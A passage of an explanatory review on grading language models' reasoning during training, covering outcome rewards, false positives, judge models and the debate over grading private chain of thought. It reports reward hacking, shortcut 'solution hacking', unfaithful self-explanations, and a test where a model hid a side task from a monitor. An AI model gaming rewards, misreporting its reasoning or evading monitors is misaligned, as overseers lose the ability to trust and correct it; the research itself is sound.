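# Grading a model's explanations during training: methods, failures and effects on generalisation

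## What it means to grade an explanation

Developers who train a language model to solve problems usually score its answers. Grading an explanation means also scoring the reasons the model gives for an answer, and using that score in training. Some researchers do this because they want solutions that a student or an auditor can rely on. Others hope that a model that learns to give good reasons will do better on problems unlike those it was trained on.

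Dividing the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 gives 1/4. Striking out the 6 in both numbers also gives 1/4, but only by coincidence. The same method turns 26/64 into 2/4, when the correct answer is 13/32. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the 16/64 cancellation in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate a false positive, their term for a right answer reached by unsound reasoning.

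An *outcome reward* is a training score that depends only on whether the final answer is right, so both solutions get full marks. An *explanation grade* scores the reasoning or justification that accompanies the answer. It can separate the two solutions if the grader notices the bad step, which people do not always do. In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells Haim Shapira's story of cancelling the 6s in front of an engineering faculty's probability class, where no student commented for more than a minute and a half.

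### How a score changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example responses and adjust the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to produce each piece of that text when given the same prompt. If the examples include worked solutions, the model learns to imitate the working too. In a common variant, the model writes the examples itself and developers keep only those with the right answer. This can let through examples with invalid working, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4.

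In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A clear published case of an outcome reward is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A program compared R1-Zero's final answers with the known ones, and another rule checked that the model had put its reasoning and its answer between the required tags. Neither check scored the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back, and it had seen models learn to exploit neural-network graders. Even without such scoring, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

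The score does not enter training raw. DeepSeek used a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which the model writes a group of responses to one prompt and a program compares each with the rest. The *advantage* of response *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is that response's reward, and the mean and the standard deviation run over the whole group. A positive advantage means that training makes the response more likely, a negative one that it makes it less likely. Suppose a model answers "Simplify 16/64" four times and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

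| Response | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| Cancels the 6s | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| Divides top and bottom by 16, but takes 64 ÷ 16 to be 5 | 1/5 | 0 | −1 |
| Guesses | 1/6 | 0 | −1 |

The mean is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the group size, which would make the advantages ±0.87 instead of ±1. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention and on the size of the group. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt, however bad some of the reasoning was.

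In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the four rows "near ideal", "lucky guess", "near-miss" and "fully bad". They sorted a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions into these groups, with human raters judging the steps, and compared the rewards each group received. Lucky guesses received rewards about as high as near-ideal solutions, and near-misses received rewards about as low as fully bad ones.

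All the same, an outcome reward can favour good reasoning on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a short proof. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. In a large group the expected advantage tends to

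(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning, and −p(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, these come to +0.61 and −0.61. A lucky guess still gains whenever it occurs, but unsound responses as a class lose.

This result depends on α being larger than β, which may not hold when the model can use a *shortcut*, a cue or recalled answer that gives right answers in training without the intended reasoning. If the shortcut succeeds as often as the intended reasoning, both expected advantages fall to zero. If it succeeds more often, their signs swap and training pushes the model away from sound reasoning. For example, cancelling digits is a poor way to simplify fractions in general, but it would never fail on a training set consisting of 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

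### Three things called an explanation

Researchers use the word "explanation" for three rather different things. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), shows all three for one fact-checking problem about whether the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA.

*Private reasoning* is text that a model writes before its answer and that isn't addressed to the user. Researchers call it chain of thought. It can run to thousands of words, and R1-Zero wrote it between special tags. Users may never see it, since several companies release only summaries.

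*Shown working* is the solution or justification that a model presents as part of its answer. Sun separates systems that answer first and then explain, systems that explain first and base the answer on the explanation, and systems that learn to produce both together. The order matters because a justification written after an answer cannot have caused that answer, but it does not determine whether the text counts as shown working. In the older experiments on school mathematics, a model wrote a single solution with the answer on its last line. The reader saw all of it, so it counts as shown working, even though the papers often call it "chain of thought".

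An *attribution* is a measure of how much each part of the input influenced the model's output. Someone computes it, rather than the model writing it. One way is to delete one word at a time and record how much the output changes. Another is to take gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes slightly. In the riots example, Sun suggests that the highest-scoring words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A list like this shows which words influenced the model's decision, but it contains no argument, so a grader can't judge its logic but can check whether the right words have high scores.

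### Valid, faithful, checkable

An explanation is *valid* if its steps are correct and support the conclusion. It is *faithful* if it reports what produced the answer. It is *checkable* if a reader can easily find out whether it is valid. These qualities often occur together, so a grader can easily assess one and believe they have assessed another.

An explanation can have all the right numbers and still be invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial word problems whose generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check every step. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A solution that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands gets the right total but fails the check.

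A valid explanation can be unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal activity found it combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, a stored result for "something near 36 plus something near 60". When they asked how it got the sum, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is valid, but the explanation leaves out part of what the model did.

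An explanation can also be faithful when the method it describes is invalid, as when a model cancels the 6s and says that it did. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) includes this distinction in the instructions for its *judge model*, a language model that applies a set of criteria and returns a grade. Under those instructions, reasoning may count as faithful even if it contains errors, and as unfaithful even if every step is correct. Barez and colleagues list soundness among the marks of a faithful explanation but don't require it, because a model can itself reason badly.

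Whether an explanation can be checked depends on both the text and its reader. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and Chen (2024) call reasoning legible when it is "clear and easy to check". In experiments on school mathematics, they found that training only for right answers can make reasoning less legible. The private reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later model, R1, DeepSeek added a small reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, and accepted a slight loss in performance. This reward is a crude way of grading an explanation. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid such losses by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker checker can verify.

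In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared the accuracy of 12 models with how useful their reasoning was to much weaker models, a measure close to checkability. They took reasoning that had led to right answers, cut it short at various points, and recorded how often the weaker models could finish the problem from the fragments. The most accurate model ranked eleventh in usefulness. Across the 12 models, higher accuracy went with lower usefulness only loosely. The correlation was −0.39, and Kimi K2 Thinking, third in accuracy, ranked first in usefulness.

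Reasoning can also be easy to read without being faithful. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, quote two steps from one model's attempt at a geometry problem. Both begin "Alternatively, maybe" and raise a possible mistake, and they look equally important. The researchers restarted the model repeatedly from points along its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The earlier step did not change that rate, while the later one, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

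### The hypothesis about generalisation

Explanation grades would be useful to a student even if they only made solutions look better. The larger claim is that a model rewarded for correct reasoning should rely less on shortcuts and therefore do better on cases unlike those in its training.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses a medical example to motivate grading explanations. A model trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were at risk learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the records did have a lower risk, but only because they had received better care. Doctors who used the model to decide who needed care would have sent home the patients in most danger. An outcome reward computed on the same records would not have penalised the model for this, whereas a doctor reading its reasons would have objected at once.

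Ross and colleagues call a model "right for the right reasons" when the rules it has learned match experts' knowledge and generalise well, so such a model generalises well by definition. Experiments can test the narrower claim that correcting a model's explanations produces a model of this kind. Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, making them match expert knowledge should make the behaviour match it too.

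The central question is whether a better explanation goes along with a change in what produces the answer. This is at least plausible for attributions, because they are calculated from the model itself. It is much less certain for written reasons. A model like Haiku could be trained to describe carrying the one more and more elegantly, yet it might still use its lookup table to add. Its grade would then rise without making it any better at unfamiliar sums.

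The hypothesis therefore also needs testing on problems where the shortcut fails. A model that learned the shortcut from those four fractions would simplify all of them correctly but get 26/64 wrong. Puduppully and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their word problems. Right answers and valid reasoning nearly coincided on problems like those in training, but coincided less often on harder ones.

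The idea of grading explanations is older than current language models. By 2007 researchers were training simple text classifiers on annotators' reasons as well as their labels. In 2017 Ross and colleagues penalised a neural network when its attributions fell on parts of the input that an expert had marked as irrelevant. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to language models, comparing grades for final answers with grades for each step of a solution. In 2024 *DeepSeekMath* included both kinds of grade in the advantage calculation. Practice then largely moved away from grading steps, and Puduppully and colleagues observe that the prominent published recipes for reasoning models reward mainly the outcome. Work on grading explanations has continued, and by 2025 Mang and colleagues were scoring whole solutions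 against a *checklist* of criteria written for the particular problem.

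## Measuring how often right answers rest on wrong reasoning

Grading explanations costs money and can go wrong, so it makes sense to check first whether grading answers alone is good enough for a given model and task. That depends partly on what the reward is for. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic scoring, that a right answer reached through flawed steps is an error only if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning. A developer who wants valid reasoning can check the reasoning behind a sample of right answers and test whether the model finds those answers without reasoning.

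### Auditing the right answers

Mang and colleagues took 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks and collected four solutions to each from a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained with an outcome reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, drafted a list of the ways in which bad reasoning had led to right answers. Four doctoral students then checked the solutions by hand and set aside the few problems they could not judge. They ended up with six kinds of false positive:

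| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero; the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule true for every n | 21 |
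| Miracle steps | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes x = 73, which is correct | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These flaws are not equally serious. A student might lose one mark for forgetting to rule out x = 0, whereas in a miracle step the written reasoning played no visible part in producing the answer. A solution can also contain several kinds of flaw. Asked to find all pairs of functions satisfying an equation, the model tried two pairs that failed and then wrote down the correct pair with no derivation. It checked this pair only for n = 1, and later made an algebraic slip that did not affect the answer.

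In the paper's comparison of human and automatic grading, the students rejected the reasoning behind 152 of this model's 403 right answers (38%), somewhat more than the 131 cases in the table. Mang and colleagues also added solutions from a second model, which they had trained on checklist scores. Across both models, the rate varied widely with the problems, from 14% on MATH500 to 53% on the harder OlympiadBench.

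Nobody can check thousands of solutions this way, so the team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. They report an F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines precision, the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds. Here a positive verdict means "sound", so the 0.90 measures how well Gemini recognised good solutions. Someone looking for bad ones needs the full counts:

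| | Gemini: sound | Gemini: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Students: sound | 462 | 93 |
| Students: flawed | 9 | 295 |

Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 flawed solutions, but the students disagreed with 93 of its 388 flags. Counting every flag would give a false-positive rate of 45%, compared with 35% based on the students' judgments. On MATH500, where most right answers had sound reasoning, 50 of Gemini's 94 flags were wrong.

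Developers can correct for this if experts label some of the flagged solutions and some of the unflagged ones. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, use the formula

true rate = c × f + m × (1 − f)

where f is the share of solutions that the judge flags, c the share of flagged solutions that experts confirm as bad, and m the share of unflagged ones that experts reject. Gemini's counts give 0.76 × 0.45 + 0.02 × 0.55, or about 0.35, which recovers the students' figure. The expert labels have to come from similar problems, though. Carrying c = 0.76 over to MATH500, where the true value was 0.47, would give much too high a rate.

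Judges can also miss faulty steps. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, compared single judge models with human labels for every step of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. When Claude Opus 4.6 flagged a step, it was right 81.7% of the time, but it found only 62.5% of the faulty steps. A developer needs some human labels to tell whether a judge's raw count is too high or too low.

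### Counting only attempts with sound reasoning

False positives also distort a common measure of what a model can do. *Pass@N* is the chance that at least one of N attempts has the right answer. *Verified Pass@N* also requires sound reasoning in that attempt. If a model makes G attempts at a problem and R of them have the right answer, then

Pass@N = 1 − (G − R choose N) / (G choose N)

Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts, drawn at random from all those a model made, is right. Verified Pass@N counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also sound. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, four of them right and only one of those soundly reasoned. Of the 120 ways to draw three attempts, 20 include no right answer, so Pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. In 84 of them, no attempt is both right and soundly reasoned, so Verified Pass@3 is 1 − 84/120, or 30%.

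A model given more attempts has more chances to reach the right answer by luck. On the 2024 AIME, the standard score of Mang and colleagues' answer-trained model kept rising as the number of attempts grew, while its verified score began to level off at around 64 attempts. At 1,024 attempts, the verified score was 26.7% and the standard score was 31.2 points higher.

Errors by the judge matter more at large N, because one wrongly accepted solution is enough to make a problem count as solved. Wen and colleagues, who call their version of the verified measure CoT-Pass@K, ran their judge three times on every solution. They reported results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice, and all three times. If a judge accepts a flawed solution with probability q and its errors are independent, it accepts that solution all three times with probability q³. But the errors may not be independent,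 since a judge that can't follow an argument may fail on it every time.

### Asking for the answer without the reasoning

An audit can find miracle steps but can't show where the right answers came from. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had access to those answers. To test this, they made it give only a final answer and listed its 64 most likely answers to each problem using beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each point.

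The right answer was on the list for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was on the list for 83% of problems where the model had produced miracle steps and 63% of problems with other kinds of false positive. Random guessing could not produce these rates, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The competition problems were also not easy for the model, which solved fewer than 20% of them on a single attempt even when it could write out its reasoning.

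Mang and colleagues think the model had memorised some answers from its original training text, but they call the evidence correlational. The candidate lists suggest that it had also learned roughly what an answer should look like. For a question whose answer was 809, its list included 807, 808 and 810. If the probe covered the same 21 miracle steps as the audit, the difference between 83% and 63% amounts to only about four cases.

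The probe is still easy to run and useful as a warning. A high score shows that a shortcut is available, though not that the model takes it. Running the same test on problems published after the model's training data ends would help separate memory from good estimation, because the model can't have memorised those answers.

### Leading models in 2025 and 2026

To see whether stronger models had the same problem, Mang and colleagues assembled 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Human graders read one solution per question from each of four leading models. They found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

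The team chose questions on which bad reasoning is known to reach the right answer, so these figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in mathematics generally. Some of the faults were also fairly mild. On one geometry question, for example, all four models overlooked the different orders in which four points could lie along a line. o4-mini also wrote so tersely that the graders may have counted omitted steps as faulty ones.

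Ren and colleagues provide a broader measurement from August 2026. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and looked for what they call solution hacking. This means getting the right answer by replacing an essential step with a shortcut, such as searching through numbers, guessing a formula or recalling the answer. The judge was a panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no model voted on its own work. Results for six of the eleven models were:

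| Model | Answers right | Share of right answers using a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

Shortcuts were much more common on harder problems. Counting both right and wrong solutions, the panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. A developer who audits a model only on easy problems could therefore wrongly conclude that its shortcuts don't need fixing.

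Ren and colleagues checked the panel against 300 solutions labelled by specialists. The panel found 61% of the shortcuts that the specialists had confirmed, so the team treats its figures as lower bounds. This is reasonable for the hard problems as a whole, but less certain for a model that seldom takes shortcuts, because the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that the specialists considered clean. When shortcuts are rare, these false alarms can outnumber the missed shortcuts and make the figure too high.

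A shortcut in this sense can still be valid. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality and multiplied candidates until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer is right. The 21% for GPT-5.5 is therefore not a false-positive rate in Mang and colleagues' sense. Ren and colleagues also ran an ordinary checker for faulty steps on solutions with right answers. It passed 15% of the solutions with shortcuts and flagged 53% of those without.

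*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports much higher figures, with flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the right answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These figures depend heavily on the automated scoring, including the choice to count reasoning as flawed if it scores below 0.8.

In a test that any developer could copy, Ren and colleagues told three of the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instruction, the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share that were right without a shortcut fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost right answers had relied on shortcuts that the models could not replace with proper derivations. But on competition mathematics, a milder instruction raised the share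 of right answers without shortcuts from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could sometimes solve those problems properly when asked. Training can only reinforce good solutions that the model sometimes produces, so grading explanations has more potential on problems like the competition ones.

### The case for grading answers alone

Outcome rewards may teach sound reasoning even when false positives are common. Wen and colleagues make the strongest case that they usually do. According to their theorem, rewarding answers alone makes sound reasoning more common as long as it reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does (α > β). They call this condition the "Logic Prior" and justify it by the knowledge a model gains before reinforcement learning. They also assume a large group of responses that includes both right and wrong answers.

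The proof takes only a few lines. Since a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected rewards for sound and unsound reasoning are α and β. With a share p of sound responses, the group's average reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

Subtracting this from each expected reward and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives

sound: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

Since σ is positive, α > β determines both signs. Because every reward is 0 or 1, σ is the square root of μ(1 − μ).

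The theorem fixes the direction of learning, but the strength depends on how often unsound reasoning succeeds. Suppose that 30% of responses are sound and that α is 0.9. The table compares a task on which unsound reasoning rarely works with one on which the model can recall most of the answers:

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward μ | 0.41 | 0.865 |
| Average advantage, sound reasoning | +1.00 | +0.10 |
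| Average advantage, unsound reasoning | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Advantage of any single right answer | +1.20 | +0.40 |
| False positives among right answers | 34% | 69% |

With recalled answers, training pushes the model towards sound reasoning only about a tenth as strongly. Even in the first column, where the theorem works well, an individual false positive receives +1.20, the same as a sound solution with the right answer.

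The average for unsound reasoning can also hide a shortcut that training strongly favours. Suppose that the 70% of responses that are unsound in the first column consist of 14% that recall the answer and are always right, and 56% that guess and are always wrong. β is still 0.2, so the theorem still holds. But recall has an average advantage of +1.20, compared with +1.00 for sound reasoning, which sometimes gives a wrong answer. Training therefore initially reinforces recall more strongly than sound reasoning.

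Research on faulty reward checks leads to a similar conclusion. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses checks that sometimes reward wrong responses or reject right ones. The direction of learning depends on the sign of J, the rate at which the check accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If "good" means soundly reasoned and the check looks only at the answer, J equals α − β. While J is positive, errors mainly slow learning, and experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors supported this. However, Gupta and Joshi find across 58 studies that this holds best for random errors. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do more harm, and a model could learn to trigger them by recalling answers.

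*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines real errors of this kind in programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs through. J was positive and, as the theory predicts, training did not increase the share of false positives in any of three model families, though in two of them the share did not fall either. Close to half of the reward that the weak tests gave wrongly went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in particular tasks. A developer should therefore break an audit down by task, since an acceptable average may hide a few tasks on which the model is learning the wrong thing.

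### What happens to reasoning under outcome rewards

To test their theory, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with outcome rewards on 17,000 mathematics problems. Earlier researchers had noticed that models without this training catch up with trained ones when both get enough attempts, and concluded that training only makes a model faster at finding solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern on the AIME when they measured Pass@K, but with CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed well ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 AIME, which appeared after the original model's training data ended.

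Many of the untrained model's extra successes were lucky. Wen and colleagues reproduce its solution to a 2024 problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model assumed the rhombus was a square and contradicted the problem's condition on where the diagonals meet, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues also tested the solutions without relying on the judge's view of what counts as sound. They took solutions from different stages of training and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on each set. Solutions from later stages produced better models, even when the judge had found errors in them. Outcome training therefore seems to have improved the reasoning in ways that a verdict of sound or unsound does not capture.

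*Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) provides some independent support, finding that answer-only training also raised the accuracy of the reasoning on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easy. Wang, Singh and colleagues had a jury of models look for defects in one open model's reasoning on the 2026 AIME. The jury found an average of 0.99 defects (0.17 fatal) when the answer was right and 4.86 (2.31 fatal) when it was wrong. The team did not validate the severity labels, but a difference of this size suggests that a right answer was good evidence of mostly sound reasoning on these problems.

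The benefit does not appear everywhere. Wen and colleagues found no clear gain on MATH-500 or AMC23, where the untrained model could already solve most problems given enough attempts. They also found no clear gain on Minerva, which has many physics questions unlike the training problems, and their theorem does not cover problems outside training. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that, on questions combining text and images, answer-only training raised accuracy but did not change the share of answers that were both right and consistent with their reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that, after such training, the written reasoning can have little effect on the answer.

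Wen and colleagues' own training run also shows a limit of outcome rewards. After 400 steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time. Yet for the median question, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the right answers. When there are no wrong answers to compare against, an outcome reward cannot correct the reasoning behind the other 30%.

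## Choosing which text to grade

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6s in its private reasoning, then shows the user working that divides the numerator and denominator by 16. When asked how it found the answer, it says it divided by 16. A grader that reads only the shown working gives full marks, while one that reads the private reasoning sees the bad step. A grader that reads the later report can tell it is false only by comparing it with the private reasoning.

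A developer can grade any of these texts, and the choice affects what the model learns. Grading private reasoning can discourage the cancelling of digits itself, because the model works towards its answer in that text. Grading shown working trains the model to present solutions that a reader can check, and grading the report trains it to admit what it did, but in either case the model could go on cancelling digits. Most of the dispute among researchers concerns private reasoning, because overseers also read it to look for misconduct.

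### The case for grading private reasoning

Under an outcome reward, one bad step in a long solution can lower the score of all the good steps. A grader that reads the reasoning, such as a model that scores each step, can identify the bad step.

Grading only the visible answer may miss problems that the model has already left out of it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models on questions with misleading hints. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the private reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. In only 0.5% of cases did the answer mention the hint when the reasoning did not.

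Rewards on private reasoning don't always reduce accuracy. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* added two such rewards to the outcome reward. One was higher when cutting the reasoning short changed the model's answer, and the other when a second model could reach the same answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. Both qualities improved, and accuracy matched that of training on answers alone. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) had less success with a reward for reasoning that other models could follow. The reasoning became somewhat shorter and more direct, but accuracy stopped improving when this reward was combined with one for right answers.

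A grader that reads only text also cannot distinguish the reasoning that produced an answer from a justification made up to fit it, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out.

### The case for leaving it ungraded

The best-known argument against grading private reasoning is in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by about forty researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. They observe that when training scores only the final output, private reasoning is not rewarded for looking good. Training changes the reasoning only to the extent that it helps the model reach a high-scoring output, so the reasoning can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their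 reward, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch this.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reveal its plans in this way. On hard problems it has to write out intermediate results, because a standard language model can only carry out a long enough chain of steps by passing some of them through the text. On easier problems it may simply tend to write out its reasoning, even though it doesn't need to. Future models may lose this tendency, so reasoning that looks harmless on an easy task is weak evidence that the model is safe.

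*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that training a model not to write certain things in its reasoning can hide misconduct without removing it. It also describes the earlier evidence as inconsistent, since in some experiments the reasoning stayed legible under training pressure.

Korbak and colleagues think that grading private reasoning might lead models to reason more safely, and might help developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to check. They do not call for a ban on it, and they accept that a developer might decide to do it if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and made the reasoning only slightly less informative. They make no recommendation on whether to show private reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but companies might then feel pressure to train the reasoning to look safe.

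Leaving private reasoning ungraded may not be enough to keep it useful for monitoring. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's report of a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI also found that Astra could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, had both signed the 2025 paper, but they disagreed publicly about Astra (TNW, 2026).

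### Company policies and accidental grading

OpenAI's policy leaves some room for grading. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says the company aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" applied directly to private reasoning. The company also tests its models' *monitorability*, meaning how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour from its reasoning.

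In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that it does not train against monitors that read private reasoning, with two exceptions. First, it had used filters that read the reasoning to select some example transcripts from earlier models. Second, a technical error gave reward code access to private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes covered office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

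Anthropic does not know how much this error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. The test does not show whether the error caused the increase.

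Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two more cases at Anthropic. In one, an error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. In the other, Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to hide Claude Opus 4's reasoning from graders. Redwood thinks that reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the 8% error. The chance of missing it would have been 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the private reasoning in many responses and checks whether the reward changes too.

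Redwood's post also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then scanned its past training runs and found that its graders had also seen private reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees and says this evidence removes about 80% of the added concern. But the measurements could have missed a small effect. Two graders that never see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their instructions differ slightly, so a 1% effect from seeing it would not stand out. Over a very large training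 run, an effect of that size might still change something the model rarely writes, without changing its average monitorability.

Outsiders know about these cases because the companies chose to disclose them. Davies and Bearman examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about private reasoning and proposed five things that all developers should report. They left out training pressure, partly because outsiders often cannot verify it and partly because companies treat training details as commercially sensitive.

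### Rewarding reasoning for what it reveals

People usually worry that grading private reasoning will teach the model to make it look good. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward based on how much the reasoning helps to predict what the model outputs next, rather than on anyone's opinion of the reasoning.

For each prompt *x*, the model writes *n* responses, each with reasoning *z* and an output *o*. The reward for response *i* is

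r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

where |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens (words or pieces of words) and π is the probability that the model assigns to that output. The first logarithm uses the output's probability after its own reasoning, and the second uses its average probability after all *n* pieces of reasoning. Suppose that there are four responses and that one of them has a one-token output. That output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four pieces of reasoning, the reward would be zero.

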